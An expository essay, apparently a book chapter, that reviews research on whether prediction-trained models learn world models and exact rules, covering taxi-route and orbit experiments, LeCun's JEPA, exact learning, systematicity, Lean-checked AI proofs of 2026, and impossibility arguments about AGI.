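A predictor can be almost always right while knowing almost nothing about the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. To predict legal moves perfectly, however, a program must have the right model of the game.

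They therefore used two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, a good model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should find the continuations that are possible after one but not the other.

The main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan, with a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three produced valid routes for at least 96% of new pairs of places, and the first found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

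The table compares these abilities with the stricter tests. The last two columns show results when the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones to simulate detours. The destination always remained reachable.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Same place treated alike | Differences between places found | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
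| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest with altered lengths | 100% | 5% | 24% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 97% |

Vafa and colleagues drew the map that best fitted each model's directions. These maps contained streets that ran at impossible angles or passed over other streets. Adding random errors at the same rate to correct directions gave a much more accurate map, so random errors don't explain the impossible streets.

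The training data seem to matter more than the objective here. All three networks learned by next-token prediction, but shortest routes contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, while random walks consist mostly of them. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on the stricter tests and with detours, while another that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games did badly on both. The last row of the table also shows that an agent can cope with a flawed map. The random-walk model treated the same place inconsistently half the time and still reached its destination on 97% of journeys with constant detours.

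These results don't conflict with the theorem if detours count as part of the environment. The model trained on shortest routes then has a failure rate of about 0.31 when 1% of turns are detours and close to 1 when half of them are, so it isn't a general agent and the theorem doesn't imply that it has a good map.

### Orbits without gravity

Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, a force that also explains much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravity. The transformer had 109 million weights and was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

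The researchers then trained the same network a little further to output the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the network had organised its knowledge around masses, distances and velocities, because Newton's force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. They used a program to find the formula that best fit the network's answers. On five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance at all. The program found Newton's law all five times when it was instead given the answers of a simple method that had received the true masses and positions.

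A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, so the network might not have been able to calculate the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave it two correct force values for each system in the test. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the resulting formula was still wrong.

Their results for Othello were more mixed. When they trained networks to output the board, the answers often had discs of the wrong colour but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. Learning to predict moves had apparently taught the networks only as much about the board as they needed for that task. This knowledge still helped a transformer learn to judge which player had more discs. It reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

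Vafa and colleagues also tested three general models from mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from a solar system and the size of the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to predict the rest. Most of the answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three, so it is weak evidence about what current models can do.

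*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) later traced the failure on orbits partly to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. At the start of training, the network had no information about which bins were close together, so it had to learn this from examples. The later study found that the trained network had learned it only roughly. A network can hardly discover a law that depends on distance if it doesn't represent distance accurately, so turning continuous quantities into tokens can make such laws harder to learn.

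Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on the coordinates themselves and added noise to the inputs so that the networks would learn to tolerate their own errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could see, and measured how well a linear formula could predict various quantities from its internal activity, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Past positions visible | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
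|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, as Kepler did. With only two positions, which are all that Newton's laws require, it computed forces. So a transformer can learn Newton's model from prediction alone, but Liu and colleagues got this result by choosing a restriction that suits Newtonian physics. The long-history networks also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Selecting for lower loss would therefore favour the ellipse model, which would be less useful for a new problem, such as steering a rocket between planets.

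This is a problem for the view that accurate prediction forces a system to understand what it predicts. The problem is limited, though, because these networks were trained only on orbits, and Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict those. A single law that covered falling apples, tides and rockets as well would be more useful to a network that had to predict them all, and general models train on much more varied data.

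### LeCun's case for predicting abstractions

Yann LeCun thinks the answer is to change what the system predicts. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, says that LeCun left Meta after 12 years to found AMI, a company that builds world models, with a reported $1 billion of initial funding. LeCun accepts that language models are useful but does not expect them to lead to real intelligence.

One of LeCun's arguments compares the data a child receives through vision with the text used to train a large language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes deliver about two megabytes a second, the child has received roughly 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, which is comparable to the model's training text, and most of it concerns the physical world. The comparison is suggestive, but successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so there is much less to learn from them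 than the number of bytes implies. Children born blind also come to understand the world, even though they receive far less visual data.

The argument against predicting pixels is stronger. Suppose a ball reaches a fork and is equally likely to roll left or right. A model trained on squared error minimises that error by predicting the average of the two pictures, which shows a faint ball on each side and matches neither outcome. A language model avoids this by giving each possible token a probability, but there are too many possible images to do the same for each one. A model that predicts pixels also uses much of its capacity on unpredictable details that rarely matter, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

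LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input. Training works as follows:

1. Take two related inputs, such as the first part of a video, *x*, and the part that follows, *y*.
2. One network, the encoder, turns *x* into an embedding *s*<sub>x</sub>. A second encoder turns *y* into *s*<sub>y</sub>.
3. A third network, the predictor, estimates *s*<sub>y</sub> from *s*<sub>x</sub>. It can also receive an action *a* and a variable *z*, which stands for whatever *x* leaves open, such as which way the ball will roll.
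4. The loss is the distance between the estimate and the real embedding:

$$L = D\big(\text{Pred}(s_x, a, z),\; s_y\big)$$

The loss compares embeddings, not images, so the encoders can lower it by leaving out whatever is unpredictable. Suppose an embedding has one number for the position of a car and another, randomly +1 or −1, for the flutter of the leaves behind it. The predictor can get the car right, but its best prediction for the leaves is 0, which always adds a squared error of 1. The encoders can remove that error by dropping the second number.

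The loss is also zero if the encoders output the same embedding for every input, because the predictor is then always right, but the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy is to add a term to the loss that penalises embeddings whose numbers hardly vary between inputs or duplicate one another. Another is to set the second encoder's weights to a running average of the first's, instead of training them directly. LeCun also limits how much information *z* can carry, because it could otherwise contain the answer.

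An encoder trained only on prediction may discard information that a later goal depends on, because the method keeps only what is predictable. For example, the result of a die roll is as random as the leaves, but a player needs to know it.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun put this kind of predictor at the centre of a complete agent with six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. The world model predicts what would follow from a proposed series of actions. A cost module scores the predicted states using fixed drives, comparable to pain or hunger, and a trained critic that estimates future costs. An actor adjusts the proposed actions until the predicted cost is as low as possible. The agent then carries out the first action and plans again. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other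 modules for each task. LeCun also proposed stacking several predictors, with the higher ones used to plan over longer periods in less detail.

In this design, engineers build goals into the cost module, whereas active inference leaves open where goals come from. The least developed part of the proposal is how the configurator should learn to turn one large task into suitable costs for the other modules.

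### Results so far

V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes, LeCun and others at Meta released in 2025, implements the predictor and a simple form of planning. The team first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of each clip. They then kept the encoder unchanged and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms, along with data on the arms' movements, so that it learned what each movement would change.

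The system plans from a photograph of the desired result. It tests many series of movements in the predictor, picks the one whose predicted embedding is closest to that of the photograph, makes the first movement and repeats the process. In two laboratories absent from the training data, it succeeded in 80% of attempts to pick up a cup and put it somewhere else, and in 65% of attempts with a box. Octo, a robot policy trained by imitation, succeeded in 15% and 10% of attempts, respectively. Planning took about 16 seconds per movement, compared with about four minutes for a model that generated video.

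This is good evidence that a system can learn about the physical world mostly by watching and then use that knowledge to act. But the tasks were very short, people had to supply photographs of the intermediate steps, and the system was sensitive to the camera's position. In the terms of Richens and colleagues, V-JEPA 2 has a world model by design but has shown competence only at shallow goals.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues supports LeCun's view that a general agent needs a world model. It doesn't support the further claim that language models are a dead end, because it applies to any sufficiently competent agent, however that agent was trained. Richens and colleagues think their result favours designs with an explicit model, since an agent that has to learn a model anyway may as well learn it directly. It is reasonable to expect such designs to be more efficient, but the theorem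 doesn't prove that they are.

Coding agents are the obvious counterexample to a strong reading of LeCun's position. They started as token predictors and now complete software tasks that would take a person days. Software doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions exactly, because an agent sees only part of a large program at a time and some of its mistakes are permanent. Still, an agent probably needs a good deal of information about what its changes will do to get through so many dependent steps so often. But software suits language models unusually well, since both the actions and their results are text. LeCun's criticism is more plausible for kitchens and workshops, where much of what an agent needs to know has never been written down.

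## Whether learning from examples can yield exact rules

An agent with a flawed map can still reach its destination if it recovers from wrong turns. But in deduction, one wrong step can make the conclusion worthless, which is why György and colleagues want researchers to aim for exact learning instead of statistical learning.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let *x* be an input, *y* the correct answer, *w* the model's weights and ℓ the loss, which in this section is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Statistical learning minimises the average loss over inputs from some distribution μ:

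$$L_{\text{average}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\big[\ell(x,y;w)\big]$$

Exact learning minimises the loss on the worst possible input:

$$L_{\text{worst}}(w) = \sup_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x}\big[\ell(x,y;w)\big]$$

The symbol "sup" stands for the largest value over all valid inputs. A model that gets one input in a trillion wrong therefore has a worst-case loss of 1, the same as a model that gets everything wrong.

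György and colleagues give the example of a string of *d* bits, split into two halves that are each read as a binary number. One rule gives "yes" if the left number is at least as large as the right one, and another only if it is greater, so the rules disagree only on ties. If *d* is 40, each half can take 1,048,576 values, so about one random string in a million is a tie. A model that has learned "greater than" when the correct rule is "at least" gets 99.9999% of random strings right, but it gets every tie wrong, so its worst-case loss is 1.

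How much this matters depends on the inputs the model later receives. Suppose the numbers are votes for and against a motion, and a motion passes on a tie. If one vote in twenty ends in a tie, the model's error rate rises from one in a million to 5%, and if every vote does, the model is always wrong. The worst-case loss equals the highest average loss under any distribution of inputs, so an exact learner stays reliable however that distribution changes. György and colleagues think that developers of general-purpose systems already want this, because they keep finding benchmarks on which a model does badly and adding training data.

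### What random examples leave undecided

Both rules fit the training data equally well if it contains no ties. The table gives the chance that a sample of random 40-bit strings contains at least one tie.

| Random examples | Chance of at least one tie |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 61% |
| 5,000,000 | 99% |

György and colleagues prove that any learner given fewer than 524,288 examples has at least a 25% chance of failing on at least one of the two rules. For strings of 100 bits, the threshold is about 560 trillion examples.

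Every string is equally likely to appear, so gaps in the data don't explain this. The rules aren't complicated either, since both are linear classifiers like the one for film reviews. They multiply the bits of the left half by 524,288, 262,144 and so on down to 1, multiply the bits of the right half by the negatives of those numbers, and add the results. "At least" gives "yes" for totals of 0 or more, and "greater than" for totals of 1 or more. Even Solomonoff's preference for short programs wouldn't help choose between the rules, because their programs are about equally long.

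A "statistical shortcut" is researchers' term for a rule that works on familiar data and fails elsewhere. In this example, no learner can rule out a shortcut until it has seen a tie, so learning one doesn't always mean the learner is flawed.

The theorem covers only learning from random labelled examples. A person or language model that reads "a tied motion passes" doesn't need to see a million votes to learn the rule. Text isn't a random sample of cases either, because people write about ties when ties cause disputes. The result is more worrying for unwritten rules that a model has to infer from data.

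### Why general-purpose learners pay this price

Examples without ties fit both "at least" and "greater than". A learner that always preferred "at least" in such cases could get that rule right without seeing a tie, but it would fail when the correct rule was "greater than". György and colleagues show that symmetric learners, which treat interchangeable things alike, can't use this strategy.

A transformer with random starting weights has no bias towards the token 0 over the token 1, or towards "yes" over "no", so swapping either pair throughout its examples doesn't change how well it learns. Suppose the examples compare two binary numbers using the rule "yes if left is at least right". Swapping the 0s and 1s makes the larger number the smaller one, so the rule becomes "yes if left is at most right". Swapping "yes" and "no" then changes it to "yes if left is greater than right". The transformer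 must therefore be equally good at learning the first rule and the last. But without ties these two rules produce the same examples, so it can't find the correct one more than half the time.

General-purpose learners have many symmetries of this kind because they start with few assumptions. Engineers can remove some by building in biases, but this makes the learner less general. Pretraining also removes some. For example, a trained language model no longer treats 0 and 1 as interchangeable, but the biases it acquires may not suit the next rule it has to learn.

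### Choosing the examples

A teacher who knows the rule can do much better than random sampling. In Dana Angluin's original 1980s version of exact learning, the learner can propose a rule and ask for a counterexample. If it proposes "greater than" when the rule is "greater than or equal to", the teacher can refute it with a single tie.

A teacher can also choose all the examples in advance. A maximum-margin learner places the boundary between "yes" and "no" as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side, so only borderline examples affect the result. For "at least", these are ties and strings whose right half is larger by exactly one. György and colleagues prove that, for any linear rule on *d* bits, some set of at most 2*d* + 2 examples (82 for 40 bits) makes this learner find exactly that rule. The bound holds because the boundary's direction is a combination of at most *d* +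 1 differences between a "yes" example and a "no" example, and each difference uses two examples.

The 82 examples have to be chosen carefully. When György and colleagues drew borderline examples at random, the number needed still grew exponentially with the length of the string. The set also has to suit the learner, and they expect a multilayer network would do very badly with so few examples. More flexible learners generally need larger teaching sets, which may be too hard to compute. György and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Guy Van den Broeck, who set a transformer's weights to solve a logic problem exactly and found that further next-token training could destroy the solution.

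### Systematicity

György and colleagues regard their result on symmetry as a mathematical version of an older argument against neural networks. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. Someone who learned English from a phrase book could know one of these sentences without the other, but no native speaker knows only one.

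People who understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "The girl loves John". This is easy to explain if the mind is a symbolic system, because a system that can build the structure loves(John, girl) from its parts can also build loves(girl, John). A neural network might learn one sentence without the other. If it learned both, that would be because of its training, not because of how it represents sentences.

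Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbolic machine and so behave systematically, but they held that the symbols, not the network, would then explain the thinking. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the point with a language of four sentences. A mind that stored all four as a list would make no mistakes, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker knows all four and nobody knows just three.

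Systematicity therefore differs from exactness. The list is exact but not systematic in this sense, and a systematic person can still make careless mistakes. Systematicity is closer to the ability to combine skills, which is the first mark of unified agency.

### Training a network to combine words

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni tried to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn with an experiment. They invented a small language whose words stand for colours or for operations on colours. In the version below, "dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue.

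| Instruction | Output | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| dax fep | red, red, red | "fep" repeats the colour three times |
| wif blicket dax | green, red, green | "blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second |
| dax kiki lug | blue, red | "kiki" reverses the order |

Someone who has understood the words can work out that "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green. The first three words give green, red, green, and "kiki" then puts the blue from "lug" in front.

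Lake and Baroni trained a transformer with 1.4 million weights on 100,000 such languages, each with its own randomly generated rules. For each language, the network received 14 examples and had to respond to new instructions. This kind of training is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. The weights stayed fixed after training, so the network had to learn each new language from the examples in its input. Lake and Baroni then gave the same test to the network and to 25 people.

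| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the output was longer than in any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |

When the network gave its most probable answer instead of a random draw, its best training run got everything right. The close match in the table is partly by design, because Lake and Baroni mixed typical human errors into the training answers at about the rate people made them.

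They also used the method on SCAN, a benchmark in which a system translates instructions such as "walk twice" into actions. In one test, the training data contain only a single example of "jump", and the system must follow instructions such as "jump around right twice". An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of these wrong, and one trained with the new method got 0.22% wrong. But the method failed completely when SCAN required longer outputs than in training, and on new sentence structures in COGS, another benchmark. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works on new tasks that resemble the training tasks, but not on tasks that go beyond them.

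*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) questions how new the test languages were. Of the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had held out, 179 used combinations of operations that had already occurred in training, with only the words and colours changed. In the three worst languages, the network answered 41%, 52% and 54% of instructions correctly. In one, it confused a word meaning "twice" with a word meaning "three times". In another, it grouped the words of an instruction differently for certain colour words, even though the structure was the same. The network typically did better than this, but if it had grasped the structure, the choice of colour should not have affected its answers.

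Goodale and Mascarenhas add that the network performs poorly on rules even slightly outside its training range. Every training language had exactly four colour words and three operations, and no operation produced more than eight colours, so the range included "repeat five times" but not "repeat nine times". They also object that even perfect behaviour wouldn't explain why the network is systematic.

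People got about a fifth of the answers wrong too, so occasional mistakes can't show that networks lack an ability that people have. The narrow range is a better objection, because the human participants hadn't practised on 100,000 similar languages, though they had used a natural language all their lives. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that large language models trained on ordinary text also learn to combine concepts in a human-like way, without specialised practice. It is less clear why, but one suggestion is that predicting some of this text requires combining new concepts, which would make next-token prediction a form of meta-learning.

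### Written steps, programs and checkers

A learned model can work towards an exact answer in steps. György and colleagues tested this with logic puzzles in which a model is given rules such as "if frail then grumpy" and a list of facts, and must decide whether a conclusion follows. In earlier work, networks that answered directly did almost perfectly on puzzles generated in the same way as their training puzzles but no better than chance on puzzles generated another way, although both methods covered the whole range of puzzles. György and colleagues instead trained a transformer to write out its working. At each step, it found a rule whose conditions were among the known facts and added the rule's conclusion to the list. Its accuracy was 1.0 on puzzles generated in the same way as its training puzzles and 0.999 on the others.

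Written steps eliminated nearly all of the shortcut, because each step is much easier to learn than the whole deduction. About one answer in a thousand on the unfamiliar puzzles was still wrong, so the learning was not exact.

Running code can remove mistakes in applying a rule. A model can write a one-line program that compares the two halves of a string, and a computer will apply it correctly to all 1.1 trillion strings of 40 bits. But the model still has to choose between "≥" and ">", and if its examples contain no ties, writing a program doesn't help it choose.

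A proof checker can also reject wrong answers. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts to prove a theorem are correct. With a perfect checker, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing an accepted proof, and no accepted proof is wrong. But the checker has to be extremely reliable, because if it accepted just 1% of the wrong proofs, about half of the accepted proofs would be wrong.

This arrangement meets only half of the requirement for exact learning, since the system never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none. The system also requires a formal statement of the problem. When a learned model translates the problem from ordinary language, the checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. György and colleagues cite results from Goedel-Prover, a 2025 theorem-proving system, in which the translations were correct 76% of the time on familiar kinds of problem and 46%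 on unfamiliar ones.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis proof

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof that combined a learned model with an exact checker. The theorem had been a conjecture by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis for about 17 years. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives an example:

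$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

The influence of a bit is the squared change in the value when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. Flipping *x*<sub>4</sub> always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of *x*<sub>3</sub> is 0.01. Flipping *x*<sub>1</sub> changes the value only when *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture was that if a polynomial of degree *d* varies appreciably, at least one bit has an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of *d*, however many bits there are.

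The theorem matters for quantum computing because, after a quantum computer has read its input *T* times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can estimate that probability by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential of the rest, until the remaining bits hardly matter. The theorem guarantees that this takes few readings. So a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary one. This limit doesn't apply to quantum algorithms that exploit a special pattern, such as Shor's method for factoring numbers.

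PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because Lean had accepted it and human experts had gone through it.

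An earlier attempt to prove the same conjecture shows why the certificate matters. Two mathematicians announced a proof in 2019 but retracted it after another mathematician found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma, as Aaronson reports in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*.

Experts had previously checked AI systems' work as well. Willison (2025) quotes Aaronson's account of explaining to GPT-5 what was wrong with its ideas, which it improved over several rounds. By October 2026, OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another famous problem in computer science, that had a Lean certificate although apparently nobody had yet understood it (Aaronson, 2026). OpenAI released 372 results that day, and some had no certificate.

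### Dividing the credit

Lean guaranteed that PSI's proof was correct but did not find it. The idea came from the model and PSI's harness, and Aaronson doesn't know how much each contributed. The case is strong evidence that a system built around a learned model can produce new, exact mathematics. It doesn't show that the model has learned to reason exactly, because Lean could have rejected any number of failed attempts before accepting this proof.

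People also rely on outside help. Mathematicians use paper and referees, and the retracted proof shows that experts still make mistakes. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves argued that if pencil and paper help someone understand a complicated sentence, the person already knew the rules of the language and only lacked working memory. The same reasoning applies to a network that solves puzzles by writing out its steps, since the network carries out every step itself. It applies less well to a model that relies on Lean, because a model that needs a checker to pick out its one correct proof in a hundred doesn't yet have a reliable way of recognising correct proofs.

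This difference matters most for everyday deductions that nobody formalises, such as applying a tax rule to a family's circumstances. György and colleagues cite many failures on simple tasks, including counting and short word problems, but these results date from early 2025 or earlier. They acknowledge that newer models had often fixed the reported problems, although people kept finding similar ones. The famous proofs of 2026 don't show whether such failures have stopped, because a search needs only one success and can therefore find a proof even if the model's reasoning is unreliable.

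Ordinary tests can't settle it completely either. To show with 95% confidence that a model makes fewer than one mistake in a million, testers need about three million trials without an error. Even then, if the trials were random 40-bit strings, there would be a 6% chance that none was a tie, in which case a model that had learned "greater than" instead of "at least" would get a perfect score.

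## Arguments that learning cannot reach general intelligence at all

Some researchers claim that learning from data can't produce human-level intelligence even approximately. This is a much stronger claim than that a learned system will get some rare cases wrong, since people make mistakes too and such a system could still be as intelligent as a person.

### A proof that human behaviour is too hard to learn

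In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect error-free examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists and Ingenia only has to find one.

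The standard for success is very low. Let *s* be a situation described in *n* bits, *B* the set of possible behaviours, and *B*<sub>s</sub> the behaviours that a person might show in that situation. Ingenia's program *A* must satisfy

$$\Pr_{s}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(*n*) is a small margin above it. The margin may shrink as the situation's length, *n*, grows, but no faster than 1 over some fixed power of *n*, such as 1/*n*². If 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. With a margin of 1/*n*² and situations of 100 bits, Ingenia's program has to succeed at least 25.01% of the time.

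Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of puzzles, such as choosing guests from 100 people to satisfy a long list of conditions about who must or can't come. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible guest lists, and nobody knows a method that always avoids an enormous search. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, and the argument assumes they are right.

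The proof is a reduction, which means that it uses a solution to one problem to solve another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true: either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which. The reduction works as follows:

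1. Suppose that a fast learning method solves Ingenia's problem.
2. Give it the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour.
3. Run the method many times, test each resulting program on new strings, and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none exists.

The answer would almost always be right, because Ingenia's method finds a program that beats chance whenever a perfect program exists, and no program can beat chance otherwise. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Perfect-vs-Chance has no quick solution, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's problem has none either.

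Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human-like but will go wrong in exponentially many situations. On this view, companies can't be on an inevitable path to general intelligence. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning, and to any attempt to assemble a mind from separately learned parts.

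### Hard in general, but perhaps not in this case

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the second step of the reduction is flawed. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn human behaviour, and it does not also have to work on arbitrary strings of bits. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a computer could quickly generate. To reach their conclusion, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard patterns.

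A problem is NP-hard because of its worst cases, so we can't tell whether a particular case is hard without looking at its structure. The guest list problem, for example, is hard in general because the conditions can take any form. But suppose that every condition involves only two people, such as "Ann or Bob must come" and "Bob and Carl can't both come". If Ann stays away, Bob must come, so Carl must stay away. A computer can follow these chains to a valid list or a contradiction almost at once, even with 100 people. With conditions such as "Ann, Bob or Carl must come", leaving Ann out still leaves a choice, and the choices multiply. Guerzhoy makes the same point with the logic problems SAT and 2-SAT.

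Human behaviour has a lot of structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. By contrast, a cryptographic function turns a message into random-looking output, and is easy to compute but practically impossible to learn from examples. People don't compute such functions in their heads, but they could with pen and paper, which suggests a way to repair the proof. Guerzhoy replies that their written steps would then be part of the data and might make learning much easier.

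Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things that machines have already learned. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. Yet a neural network learned to label those photographs well in 2012. The proof would even imply that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable.

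The ImageNet network succeeded partly because it was designed to look for the same small patterns in every part of an image, which suits photographs. Researchers call such a built-in preference an inductive bias. A repaired proof would have to show that no learner has biases that suit human behaviour, and Guerzhoy knows of no proof of that. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite either, so the theoretical question remains open.

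However, existing language models make the strong conclusion hard to believe. They usually give sensible replies to a page of text, which a program that chose words at random would almost never do. Van Rooij and colleagues expect rigorous tests to reveal differences from human behaviour, and such tests often do. But the threshold in their theorem is barely above chance, so some mistakes don't show that a model falls short of it.

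### How much of the work people do

Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that current and foreseeable models can't achieve general intelligence, though future inventions might. A general intelligence would have to handle the full range of problems that people handle, including deciding what the problem is and how to represent it. In current AI, people make those decisions and the machine only adjusts its weights.

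Roitblat calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt" and lists 17 human contributions to a generative model, including the training data, the number and types of layers, the choice of problems and the prompt. The only machine contribution he lists is adjusting the weights by gradient descent.

One of Roitblat's examples is a program for Bongard problems, visual puzzles that show two groups of six drawings and ask what all the drawings in one group share and those in the other lack. The program's neural network did fairly well, but its developer had first trained it on a million images made from 24 basic shapes and had simplified the task to choosing which of two images belonged with a group. Similarly, in a medical study, a language model working alone appeared to diagnose patients better than doctors who used the same model, but the researchers had worked on its prompt for a considerable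 time, while the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes.

Roitblat thinks that the hardest part for machines is solving "insight problems", which need a new way of looking at the question. Suppose someone cuts two opposite corners, both red, off a chessboard. Can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? Trying every arrangement would take a very long time, since even the complete board has over 12 million coverings. But each domino covers one red square and one black one, and the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black ones, so the dominoes can't cover it. Roitblat writes that current models can repeat such insights from the web but couldn't solve an insight problem that has no known answer.

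The list of contributions is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers who set up the learning process, not what the trained network can do. People don't design their own brains or invent their first language, but we still credit them with the thinking they do later. Insights also don't have to come from approaching the answer gradually. A model can make many separate attempts, and in mathematics a proof checker can identify one that succeeds.

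In 2026, AI systems proved both the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture and the Unique Games Conjecture, which contradicts Roitblat's prediction about problems with no known answer. Roitblat could reply that such proofs might come from long, routine searches without any new way of looking at the problem. Success alone doesn't reveal the method, but this reply makes the claim about insight much harder to test.

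People still did much of the framing. Aaronson and Ambainis stated their conjecture, PSI built the harness, and others had built the proof checker. Systems did worse when they had to do more of the framing themselves, as with the AI evaluations that METR's staff found useless. This was only one task, but it fits Roitblat's view that choosing and framing a problem takes different abilities from solving it. The evidence from 2026 therefore supports a narrower version of the argument, that AI systems can find new solutions to difficult problems but are much less reliable at working out which problems are worth solving.

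### A world with no stable distribution

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Their argument can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer can do only what a mathematical model describes.
2. The human brain and its surroundings are complex systems, whose behaviour depends on context and history and never settles into a fixed pattern.
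3. Nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of such a system, whether by hand or by training on data.
4. Human-level intelligence in a machine would require such a model.
5. Therefore, no machine will ever have human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith had applied similar reasoning to conversation in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They argued that conversation varies as much as human life does and that much of its meaning is never spoken, so no data set could be large enough to train a machine to converse. Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject, which makes this version of the argument much less convincing.

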